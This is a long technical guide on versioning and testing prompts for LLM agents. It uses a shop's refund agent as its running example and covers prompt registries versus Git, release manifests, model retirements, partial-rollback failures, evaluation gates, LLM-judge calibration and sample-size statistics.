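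hamel.dev also objects that prompt-management tools can't easily run an application's own code. A product manager who tries out a new wording in the registry's interface may be testing it without the order lookup, the refund tool or the help pages.

Some agents generate their prompts in code. *Harness Engineering* describes Pi, a small coding agent that builds its system prompt with about 170 lines of code. Each tool contributes its own snippet of instructions, so the prompt changes with the set of tools in use. A registry could store the snippets, but there is no single finished prompt to version.

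A prompt registry lets the people who know what a prompt should say edit it themselves. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) argues that policy teams, domain experts and content reviewers should be able to change an agent's behavior without touching application code. At the shop, the support manager, not the engineers, knows the returns policy. If the holiday return deadline changes on a Friday afternoon, she can correct the prompt in two minutes, while a code release might have to wait until Monday. The team can also restore the old wording quickly during an incident. MLflow's *Prompt Registry for LLM and Agent Applications* also describes a web page for editing prompts and an audit trail that shows who changed each prompt and which environments received it.

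The strength of this argument depends on the team. According to hamel.dev, lawyers and accountants at GitHub used the company's web interface for Git without much difficulty. GitHub is about the most favorable place for that, and a retailer's support department may find it harder. But speed matters less than it first appears. After their outages, Cloudflare's engineers decided that configuration rarely needs to reach everyone within seconds, and a refund rule seems no more urgent than a bot filter.

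Mixed designs keep some of the advantages of both approaches. The workflow developed in *A Practical Guide* stores all prompts in a separate GitHub repository, and the agents load them at runtime. Prompt changes go through Git review and don't require an application release. But the prompts are no longer in the same commit as the code, so the photo tool and its instructions can still reach production at different times.

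A team can set up Langfuse to copy each new prompt version to a Git repository. The copy is a backup and a convenient place to read the history, but it doesn't control which version the agent gets, because the agent still gets its prompt from the registry. The team can use Git to control releases by reviewing each change as a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues discuss before accepting) and having an automatic job move the `production` label only after they accept it.

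*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) chose Langfuse to store versions and a separate component to fill in templates. It rejected Portkey, which combines a prompt store with a gateway for model calls, partly because two components would then have had conflicting ownership of the prompts. Mixed designs generally carry the same risk. If Git and the registry both contain the refund prompt, the team has to decide which copy takes precedence when they differ.

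Langfuse suggests that a team should choose where to keep its prompts by who edits them and how often. For an agent, how closely the text depends on the code seems at least as important. Instructions that name tools or expect particular variables belong with the code that defines them, while the returns policy, which depends on neither, could reasonably be kept in a registry. A team can keep strict records either way. Ge and colleagues describe a customer-management system that stores, for each prompt version, a cryptographic identifier computed from the content, the approval and the time of deployment. Nobody seems to have compared how often teams release a bad prompt when they use a registry and when they keep prompts with the code.

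### How teams manage prompts in practice

The research on actual practice covers public code and developers' own habits much better than it covers companies' registries.

Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2025), in *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts*, surveyed 74 software professionals in May 2025. Only 11% regularly reused prompts, and 46% never did. Thirty-four followed no guidelines, and three followed a standard set by their organization. Most said they refined a prompt until the output was "good enough", without a formal criterion. But the survey asked about prompts people write for help with their own programming. Someone may have little reason to version a throwaway question to a coding assistant but still be careful with a prompt that serves customers. The researchers also recruited respondents through their professional networks and LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough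 even for programming prompts.

Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, studied code that calls language models, using 93,142 Python files from a January 2024 dataset. They searched for self-admitted technical debt, meaning comments in which programmers admit to taking a shortcut, often marked "TODO". They found 6,042 such comments and classified a sample of 998. Prompts were the largest of five categories specific to language models, with 66 comments (6.6%), followed by settings such as temperature with 45 and frameworks with 43. The five categories total 181 comments, so more than four-fifths of the sample concerned other kinds of shortcuts.

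The most common complaint in those 66 comments was that prompts were not configurable enough. One programmer noted a workaround because the prompt couldn't go in a settings file, and another planned to replace a hard-coded city name with a variable. Registries and templates address this problem. Dingler objects to the method because programmers can only admit what they have noticed. A team with no tests doesn't know that its last edit made the agent worse, so it leaves no comment. The 6.6% figure probably understates the amount of neglected prompt work, although his argument gives no way to estimate by how much.

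The most detailed evidence comes from *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), which traced prompt changes through the Git histories of popular Python projects up to August 2024. It found 1,262 changes in 243 of the 1,568 projects that met its criteria for size and activity. Developers added material more than three times as often as they removed it (30.1% of edits against 8.8%), so prompts tend to grow. They most often changed instructions and constraints on how to do the task, such as the refund rule, and almost never changed the task itself.

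These developers seldom explained their prompt edits in Git commit messages. Of 931 commits that changed a prompt, 204 mentioned the prompt in the message, and 142 of those used generic phrases such as "Update prompts". Only about 7% of the commits had a message with anything specific about the prompt change. Commit messages in a registry would presumably be no more informative unless the team required them and someone read them.

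Some edits made prompts contradict themselves. In one prompt that required chapters of "a meaningful length", a developer added "Keep it short!" further down. In another, a developer reduced the size of each block of generated code from 400 lines to 150 at the top of the prompt but left an instruction to generate the next 400 in the last line. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 such cases. They checked only the 205 changes that a language model had flagged as suspicious, so there may be more. A reviewer who reads only the diff would miss both examples, because a diff shows the changed line with a little of its surroundings and the conflicting line is elsewhere, so reviewers probably need to read the whole prompt.

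The study also found that 59.7% of the commits that changed a prompt added a feature. This suggests that prompts often change together with code, which favors storing them in Git rather than a registry. The support is modest because a language model sorted the commits by purpose, using a method with a reported accuracy of 51% in earlier work. The sample also contains only prompts written into Python files, so it excludes teams that had moved theirs to a registry.

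Skills have a similar history, since they are usually files in a project's repository. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the first and last revisions of 2,608 skills for coding agents and measured the edits' effects. Across 16 open-weight models, adding a rule raised compliance with that rule in a single answer by an average of 0.41. Blind judges found a smaller improvement in the agents' final work, 0.10 in correctness. An edit can therefore change a model's behavior as intended without improving the final work much.

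In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to rerun prompts from 101 projects with documented changes to see whether the edits had the intended effect. Only seven projects had test cases or example inputs that made this possible.

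## Versioning model, prompt, tools and retrieval index together

Suppose a refund agent sent a customer's money to the wrong card in May, and the log shows that prompt version 12 was live that day. In June an engineer reruns the conversation with version 12, and the refund goes to the right card. She can't conclude much from this, because the agent's behavior also depends on its model, tools and retrieval index. Since May, the provider may have updated the model, another team may have reworded a tool description, and someone has almost certainly edited the help pages in the index.

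*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) calls this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Its main example is a model trained on many input features. If the values of one feature shift, retraining can change the weight the model gives to all the others. The mechanism is different for the refund agent, because nobody retrains its model. The harness joins the prompt, tool definitions and retrieved passages into one input, and the model interprets each part in light of the rest. Taken literally, the principle is an exaggeration, since most edits to a help page change almost nothing, but a team often can't tell in advance which edits will matter.

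Sculley and colleagues also warn that when one model is trained to correct another's errors, improving the first model can make the combination worse. System prompts carry the same risk, because many of their lines exist only to correct an earlier model's errors.

### Two cases of coupling

Dingler cites the fall in GPT-4's accuracy that Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of two models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, both with and without an instruction to think step by step. Half of the numbers were prime.

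| Model version | Correct without the instruction | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% |

When GPT-4 was asked whether numbers were prime, the same instruction raised the March version's accuracy by 24 percentage points but did not improve the June version's. The June version ignored the instruction and usually just answered "No". It classified nearly 99% of the numbers as not prime, so its 51% accuracy is a poor measure of its arithmetic. With GPT-3.5, the instruction slightly reduced accuracy in March but greatly improved it in June.

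The harness also affected the results. The researchers gave GPT-4 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. The share of answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers stripped the marks, 70% passed, so a few lines of harness code would have turned the drop into an improvement.

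These are old models, but providers still change models without changing their names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

In the second case, Anthropic changed the prompt because the model had changed. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The old instruction was to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic accepted that this rule would sometimes be wrong because earlier models often wrote incorrect comments. The new instruction is to match the style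 of the surrounding code. Anthropic also found that rules in the system prompt, skills and user requests often contradicted each other, and the model had to work out which to follow.

Anthropic kept some of the removed text by moving the guidance on code review and verification into skills and the instructions for using tools into the tool descriptions. Someone who compared only the two system prompts would overestimate how much guidance Anthropic had deleted.

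Anthropic says the cut caused no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but its internal tests had not shown the harm from the word limit it added in April either. The cut does show that one prompt no longer suits all of Anthropic's models. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, says each model now has its own system prompt and older models keep the full one (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). A harness that switches to an older model when the main one is overloaded therefore needs to switch prompts too.

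Anthropic had earlier made a smaller change of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that the company softened the prompt, for example by replacing "MUST" with "should". In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, an Anthropic engineer says that prompts started short, grew as models got better at understanding them, and are now shrinking again.

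But prompts sometimes transfer well between models. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-support system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They tried the existing prompt on eleven other models. Three had trouble producing the required XML format, and adding examples to the prompt fixed one of those. Most of the rest answered at least as well as the old model. For one of them, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the team also rewrote the prompt by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better. The final comparisons used only 51 internal questions and 200 public ones, so the team could have missed modest differences. This prompt probably depended less on the model because it had one narrow job, answering from supplied documents, whereas Claude Code's prompt covered many kinds of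 work.

### A manifest for the refund agent

A release bundle is the recorded combination of parts that a team tests and deploys as one unit. The record itself is a manifest, a short file that a build server can write automatically. One for the refund agent might look like this:

```yaml
bundle: refund-agent-42
replaces: refund-agent-41
model:
  platform: Claude API
  snapshot: claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929
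  retires: 2026-11-30
parameters:
  temperature: 0.2
  max_tokens: 1024
  reasoning: off
prompt:
  version: 20
  sha256: 9c1e...
skills:
  damaged-goods: {version: 6, sha256: 47ab...}
tools:
  schemas_sha256: e02d...
retrieval:
  index: help-pages-2026-10-05
  embedding_model: text-embedding-3-small
harness:
  commit: 5f3a9d1
evaluation:
  test_set: refunds-v9
  scorer: final-order-state-v3
  passed: 870 of 920 runs
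```

The `sha256` entries are hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. If a single character of the prompt changes, its hash no longer matches the entry. A version number is easier to discuss, but two copies with the same number can still differ.

The reasoning setting is easy to leave out of a versioned configuration. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on partly harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. But the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. Kaplan damaged this model on purpose, so the result doesn't show that commercial models behave this way. Still, teams do reduce reasoning to save money, and test results at one setting may be a poor guide to behavior at another.

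The evaluation entry needs the scoring method as well as the score. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), one model upgrade lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under loose scoring.

A manifest lets the `production` alias point to a bundle instead of a prompt. The harness reads the manifest when a conversation starts and uses the listed parts until the conversation ends.

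### A partial rollback that fails

Without a bundle, a team can roll back one part and leave the others unchanged. Suppose that in bundle 41, the tool `return_delivered_order_items` had an argument called `payment_method_id`, and prompt version 19 instructed the model to put the customer's original payment method there. For bundle 42, engineers renamed the argument `refund_to` and made it optional. If it is missing, the refund goes to the customer's default payment method. Prompt version 20 uses the new name but also has a new greeting that customers dislike, so a manager restores version 19 of the prompt and changes nothing else.

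1. The harness sends prompt version 19 with the new tool definition. The model receives one argument name in the prompt and another in the definition.
2. In most conversations the model probably follows the definition, and the refund goes to the right place.
3. In some it follows the prompt and sends `payment_method_id`. A strict tool would reject the unknown argument, and the model could try again. This one ignores it, finds no `refund_to`, and uses the default.
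4. A customer who paid with a gift card gets the money on a credit card. The call succeeded, so the error monitor stays quiet.

Version 19 had passed its tests, but only with the old tool definition. Rolling back to all of bundle 41 would restore that definition. The rollback would still fail if the order service behind the tool no longer accepted the old name, so the service needs to accept both names for as long as the team might want to return to bundle 41.

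Rolling back only the model can cause similar trouble. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It measures regression as the share of a model's correct judgments that its replacement gets wrong when the prompt stays the same. With one prompt, the regression was 6.7% when moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 21.8% when moving back. With a second prompt, regressions were much higher for nearly all model families. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs. Rolling back the complete bundle at least restores a combination the team has tested, whereas the old model may never have run with the newer prompts and tools.

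### How far each part can be pinned

A team can keep an old software library for years. A hosted model eventually stops accepting requests, whether or not the team has pinned it. Providers differ in how much warning they give:

| Provider | Promised notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants, as little as two weeks for previews | `gpt-5-2025-08-07`: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
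| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November 2026 |
| Google | An "earliest" date for generally available models, at least two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google moved the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026 |

The policies come from Kim (2026), *When the Model Retires*, and the Sonnet dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic had promised to keep Sonnet 4.5 until at least 29 September 2026, and it sent the retirement notice the next day. A team that expects retirement on such a minimum date should have about two months left after it, but not much more.

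Retirement dates depend on the platform as well as the model. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own dates for Claude models, and *The change, and the date that matters* notes that Microsoft's Azure has a separate calendar for OpenAI's. Azure may also replace a model before its retirement date. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft planned to start upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March 2026, three weeks before retirement, so a team waiting for an error message would have missed the change.

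Kim searched GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model and matched 3,933 of them to official shutdowns. After correcting for false matches, he estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days across all the matched changes. In a hand-checked sample of the late changes, 40% were repairs to live systems and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, so the 82% figure is not the share of applications that broke. Some of Kim's search terms, such as `model_not_found`, probably also found repairs more often than other changes. Longer notice seems to reduce late changes. About 14% of changes were late for an OpenAI service with a year's notice, compared with 79% to 97% for Claude models with about 60 days. But the OpenAI service required developers to rewrite code rather than change a name, which may also have made them plan ahead.

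Replacing a model often requires changing more than the model name. Some new models reject a `max_tokens` setting or a temperature that the old model accepted. In about 8% of the genuine replacements that Kim's team checked, the application had hidden the error. One dog-recognition program identified every dog as a golden retriever. Applications that used only prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code, while those with agents or tools needed 63. Only 4.5% of the messages accompanying the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. *AI Assurance* (2026) argues that teams should treat a model migration as a release in its own right rather than a routine update, which seems right given these problems.

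An undated model name may keep working for longer than a dated snapshot, but the team gives up control over when the model changes. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether it is safe to make this switch from the dated GPT-5 mini snapshot to plain `gpt-5-mini`. Undated names can also expire. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` and `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` among the models the company is withdrawing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where possible, rerunning evaluations after every model update, and keeping some test cases that reveal a model's characteristic behavior.

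**Tools.** If the shop writes its own tools, their definitions are in its repository and each commit records their exact text. Many agents also get tools from remote servers through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness requests the server's tool list and receives the current names, descriptions and arguments. The server's operator can reword a description at any time, and the new text goes straight into the agent's input. To guard against this, the harness can hash the definitions it receives and compare the result with the hash in the manifest. If they differ, it can stop using the server or alert an engineer. The hash doesn't cover the program behind the definitions, which may start behaving differently under the same description. For a tool that moves money, the shop might prefer to run its own copy of the server.

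It usually makes more sense for the shop to pin how its retrieval index is built than to freeze the index completely. The documents can then change, with a dated snapshot saved for each rebuild. Sculley and colleagues recommend frozen copies of unstable inputs but warn that the copies go stale. If the shop changed its holiday return deadline last week, a rollback to last month's index would bring back the wrong date.

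Building the index may involve another hosted model, an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that a program can find passages similar to a customer's question. The questions have to go through the same model as the passages, so if the provider retires it, the shop has to rebuild the whole index, even if no help page has changed. In 2026, *Deprecation notice*, a forum post listing OpenAI's upcoming shutdowns, included a correction saying that the embedding model `text-embedding-3-small` will stay.

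Skills are the easiest part to pin, since a team can usually store them as files in Git. A request to Anthropic's API can specify either a fixed version of an uploaded skill or the latest one, and a production agent should normally use a fixed version. Anthropic advises splitting long skills into several files, so a skill's hash should cover its whole folder, including scripts. Even a pinned skill can break if it refers to a tool that has changed.

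If a team runs its own harness, a Git commit is enough to identify the version, provided the commit also pins the versions of the libraries the harness uses. A provider can withdraw a hosted harness, just as it can withdraw a model. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down Agent Builder, its visual tool for assembling agents, on 30 November 2026.

A complete bundle remains available for rollback only until its first part expires. If part $i$ stops working at time $t_i$, the last possible moment is

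$$t_{\text{rollback}}=\min_i t_i.$$

The shop can roll back to bundle 42 until 30 November at the latest, when the bundle's model retires. Before then, it must test another bundle that uses a different model, or it will have nothing to roll back to.

### One version number or several

If the whole bundle has a single version number, every change creates a new bundle and a new test run. This makes rollback simple, and "bundle 42" in an incident report refers to one exact combination. The drawback is repeated testing. If the shop rebuilds its index every night, edits the prompt three times a week and changes a tool once, it creates eleven bundles a week. At the earlier estimate of about $560 for eight runs of the shop tests, testing them costs roughly $6,200 a week, and more than half of that is for index rebuilds that usually change very little. A small prompt fix may also have to wait behind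 an unrelated tool change that failed its tests.

The alternative is to number each part separately and keep a list of the combinations that have passed testing. The support team can then release a prompt without asking the search team for a new build number. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Seven parts with two versions each make 128 combinations, which would cost about $72,000 to test at the same price. Nobody would test them all, so the deployment program has to reject any combination that isn't on the list. Otherwise, the same rollback failure could happen again.

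Changing the model requires a lot of testing, whether the components are versioned together or separately. *AI Assurance* describes applications in which one question passes through a safety check, a classifier, a query rewriter, an answer generator and a formatter, each with its own prompt. Replacing the model means testing all five prompts again.

For the refund agent, the best compromise seems to be one bundle number for the model, prompt, skills, tool definitions, parameters and harness, and a separate number for the index contents. The bundled parts can refer to one another or depend on one another's format. Index updates can get a cheaper nightly check that a few dozen common questions still retrieve the right pages, which leaves four full test runs a week, for about $2,200. A new help page could still contradict the prompt in a way the nightly check misses, so the team should occasionally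 run the full tests on the current index.

### Tying an answer to its bundle

A manifest helps with an investigation only if the team can find out which bundle produced a particular answer. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic had this problem with its research agent. Users reported that the agent missed easy-to-find information, but the developers couldn't tell whether it had written poor searches, chosen bad sources or hit a tool failure. They found the causes after adding traces, which are step-by-step records of each run.

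Each of the refund agent's model calls should have its own record of the bundle number, the index snapshot, the identifiers of the retrieved passages and the model name in the provider's response, which may be more specific than the name in the request. One record per conversation isn't enough, because the harness may switch to a backup model halfway through.

The record also has to include what the model received. Claude Code loads some skills and tool definitions only when the model needs them, so two conversations on the same bundle can have different instructions. A log of the skills and tools loaded at each step records these differences. The team may also want to keep the full input for a limited time, since a hash can show that two inputs differ but not how. Full inputs contain customers' names and orders, so access needs to be restricted.

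Even with a complete record, the engineer may not get the same answer again. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed. An engineer investigating May's misdirected refund should therefore run the conversation several times on both the May bundle and the current one before she blames the refund on a difference between them.

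## Testing a prompt change before release

An evaluation gate runs a release candidate on a set of test cases and blocks it unless the results meet conditions the team set in advance. The refund agent's gate should block the support manager's new rule, which lets customers choose where their refunds go, before any money reaches the wrong card. The gate can run on the same continuous-integration server that tests the shop's code.

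### How a gate works

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed regression suite after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of search results, and after major updates to the documents. Langfuse can start a run when someone saves a new prompt version, so a manager doesn't have to ask an engineer. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a marketing assistant whose tests ran whenever a programmer merged code into the main branch. That trigger alone would miss an edit made in a prompt registry. It would also miss a provider's unannounced model update, so teams should run the tests on a schedule too.

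A test case for the refund agent needs a customer's request, the order database's starting contents, and the contents it should have at the end. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, requires four kinds of case: ordinary requests, borderline ones, failures such as an unavailable policy service, and hostile requests. Song also keeps some expert-checked cases as a held-out set, which the people who write prompts can't see. If someone opens a held-out case to debug a change, it moves to the ordinary suite and a new case replaces it. Without this rule, a team slowly fits its prompt to the tests, and a program that tries hundreds of wordings does this much faster.

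The tools in a test must respond like the real ones without making real payments. A simple method is to replay recorded tool results in their original order, but this breaks if the old version looked up the order first and the new prompt leads the agent to look up the customer first. Song instead uses the arguments of each call to find the matching recorded result. *Chronicle* (2026) turns an incident into a repeatable test by running new code at chosen points and taking everything else from the recording. Recordings don't cover calls that the old version never made, such as a refund to a different card, so refund tests need a simulated database.

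The gate then runs each case, often several times, and scores the results. Ordinary code can check whether the refund went to the gift card and whether the agent looked up the order first. An LLM judge can assess what is hard to express in code, such as whether the agent explained a refusal correctly. People label a sample of the conversations, mainly to check the judge. Song uses code alone for rules about safety and permissions, which seems right for anything involving money.

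Maiorano's gate applied five thresholds, for completed tasks, memory of the conversation, response time, safety, and citing sources where an answer needed them. It promoted a build that met all five, rejected one that fell below 70% of any threshold, and held the rest for an engineer. It ran 38 times in four weeks, while the test suite grew from 59 cases to 133. It rejected only the first two builds. Both had completed every task and would have passed without the threshold for sources, but they cited sources in only half of the cases that needed them.

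This is a good argument for scoring different qualities separately. It is weak evidence that the gate catches regressions, because Maiorano defines a severe failure as a build that falls below the gate's own limits. Fixed thresholds also allow large declines. The assistant had completed 92–95% of tasks in earlier tests and the threshold was 80%, so its completion rate could fall 12 points and still meet the threshold. A gate should therefore also compare the candidate with the version in production, using the same cases and scorers.

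Even a good gate can't distinguish a mistake from a change of policy. If the shop wants customers to choose where refunds go, the new prompt will fail the old test cases even though it works as intended. Song addresses this with an order of work in which the business owner first changes the written rule, then the test cases are updated, and the prompt is changed last.

### Calibrating an LLM judge

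To find out how far to trust a judge, the shop has people label some of the conversations the judge has scored. Song asks at least two experts to label a sample independently. If the experts keep disagreeing, the rule is probably ambiguous, and the team should rewrite it before calibrating the judge.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

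$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 95 of 100 answers that people labeled good and fails 70 of 100 that they labeled bad. An agent with a true pass rate of 80% then scores 82%. If its true rate falls to 77%, its score falls to about 80%. The judge's errors shrink the three-point drop to about two points, which takes more test cases to detect.

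The correction is uncertain. With only 100 bad answers, the true specificity could easily be nine points higher or lower than 70%, which puts the first agent's corrected score anywhere from about 77% to 82%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about small calibration sets for this reason, and adds that a calibration based on one model's answers may not hold for another's. It may not hold between two prompts either. If the new prompt produces warmer apologies and the judge favors them, the judge will pass more bad answers from the new version than from the old. The shop should therefore have people label answers from both versions.

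A judge can also disagree with other scorers because it checks different things. Maiorano compared an LLM judge with the marketing assistant's gate on 60 cases and found agreement of 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge evaluated only the answers, so it couldn't detect slow responses or requests sent to the wrong part of the system, but it found poor content that the gate's structural checks missed.

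### Why the judge needs a version number

A judge consists of a model, a scoring prompt and a scoring scale, and changing any of them can shift the agent's score even when the agent hasn't changed. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had different versions of the same models review research papers. In one test, with a prompt to give accepting scores to roughly the top 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The sample was only 24 papers, but the gap between these two versions was at least 43 percentage points under every prompt and setup tried.

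An update can make a judge stricter or more lenient, and it can also make the judge give almost every item the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested updates to three open-weight models on 348 research proposals. One model became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific rationale for each one. The same model could still separate good from bad in code reviews, so a judge needs to be checked separately on each task.

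The bundle's manifest should pin the judge's model snapshot, scoring prompt and scale. *Who Drifted* (2026) keeps its judges' prompts as numbered versions in a registry, as a team would with the agent's prompts. When a provider retires the judge's model, Zhang and Yang suggest auditing the replacement with about 200 calls on examples of known quality. If all the scores have shifted together, the team can recalibrate. If the examples now rank in a different order, it has to rescore everything, and if most scores have bunched at one value, it shouldn't use the new judge. Zhang and Yang set the exact limits for these cases after seeing part of their data and then tested them on only two more pairs of models, so the limits are a starting point.

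If a team has kept the conversations from its last test run, rescoring them is fairly cheap because the team pays for the judge's calls but doesn't have to run the agent again.

### How many test cases a gate needs

Suppose the deployed prompt handles 80% of cases correctly and the new one only 77%. The shop accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real drop of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of cases:

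$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, 0.03, and the numbers in parentheses come from the two risks. The variance $\sigma^2$ depends on how the shop runs the test. If each version gets its own random sample of cases, the variances of the two versions add up:

$$\sigma^2=0.80\times0.20+0.77\times0.23=0.337,\qquad N\approx2{,}940\ \text{per version}.$$

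If both versions run on the same cases, the only informative ones are those where the versions differ. Say 6% are pass-to-fail flips, which the old version passes and the new one fails, and 3% flip the other way. Then

$$\sigma^2=0.06+0.03-0.03^2=0.0891,\qquad N\approx777.$$

Pairing helps because neither version can get easier cases by luck. Kotawala compared both methods on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, where pairing typically cut the number of cases needed by a factor of 2.15. Two versions of one prompt probably agree more often than two different models, so the saving should usually be larger. But the saving depends on how many cases flip. If 12% of cases flip one way and 9% the other, the difference is still three points, but the shop needs about 1,820 cases.

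Kotawala shows that applying the usual adjustment for pairing to the results of a textbook formula or either of two common software tools gives only half the number of test cases needed. For a comparison of 65% with 60%, the result is 515 cases instead of the correct 1,028.

The shop's suite has 115 cases. If about 9% of them flip between pass and fail, the smallest drop the suite can detect with 80% power is between seven and eight percentage points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the same problem in language research, where small test sets can detect only large differences.

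Even 777 cases may give a less precise result than their number suggests if many of them resemble each other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, and once Miller allowed for this, the margin of error was three times as large. If the shop writes ten variants of one bad refund, it should treat them as a group rather than as ten independent cases.

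### Flips that an average hides

Suppose the shop has built up a suite of 800 cases and runs both prompts on it:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old prompt passes** | 600 | 40 |
| **Old prompt fails** | 48 | 112 |

Suppose a new prompt raises the pass rate from 80% to 81%, but 40 test cases that used to pass now fail. A release gate that checks only the average would let the prompt through. If 30 of those 40 cases are refunds to gift cards, the new prompt has broken gift-card refunds while improving something else, perhaps answers about late parcels.

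McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, compares the two kinds of flip. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it for two prompts on the same programming problems. With $b$ flips from pass to fail and $c$ from fail to pass, it computes

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(40-48)^2}{88}\approx0.73,$$

which is far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test therefore misses the broken gift-card refunds as well. It can only say whether one kind of flip clearly outnumbers the other, so the shop needs to sort the flips by type of request.

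Song constructs an example of a system that approves product reviews. After a prompt edit, the system needlessly refers angry reviews to a human in 3 of 20 cases, down from 10, and the overall pass rate goes up. But the system now publishes three reviews that contain customers' personal data. Song's gate has a separate condition for each type of case, and a single failure on a privacy case blocks the release.

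Some flips are noise, so blocking a release for every one would be too strict. If a case passes in 90% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time, and half of those disagreements will be a pass followed by a fail, which looks like a new failure. In a suite of 115 such cases, rerunning an unchanged prompt would produce about ten of these false alarms. *evalci* (2026) notes that a model's scores in two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The shop can run the deployed prompt against itself to see how many flips to expect. It can then rerun the flipped cases several times on both versions and judge them by the reruns alone, because they were chosen for failing in the first run.

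### Deciding with a margin

A suite of 20 cases almost never finds a significant difference between the old prompt and the new one. Many teams would probably release the new prompt if a test found no significant difference, which makes a change easier to release when it is tested badly.

A team using a non-inferiority margin decides in advance how large a drop it could accept, say three points, and releases the new prompt only if the test shows that a larger drop is unlikely. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) similarly defines a regression as a new pass rate lower than the old one by more than a set margin.

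With 780 paired cases and 9% of them flipping, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 points on either side of the measured difference. If the new prompt scores half a point lower, the interval runs from −2.6 to +1.6, and the shop can release it. If it scores 1.5 points lower, the interval runs from −3.6 to +0.6, and the shop can't. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case. With 115 cases, the interval extends 5.5 points each way, so the shop couldn't release the new prompt even if it scored the same as the old one.

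The test sometimes delays good changes. With 780 cases, a prompt that is exactly as good as the old one has about an 80% chance of passing. Bhardwaj therefore allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", which means the team needs more evidence. Small losses can also accumulate, because five releases that each lose two points could all pass while the agent gets ten points worse. Occasionally comparing the agent with a much older version would show the total loss.

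The refund agent's gate could combine these ideas:

1. One refund to a forbidden payment method, in any run, blocks the release.
2. The interval for the overall difference must stay above −3 points.
3. If it doesn't, the shop adds cases or holds the release.
4. A reviewer reads every pass-to-fail flip that recurs in the reruns.

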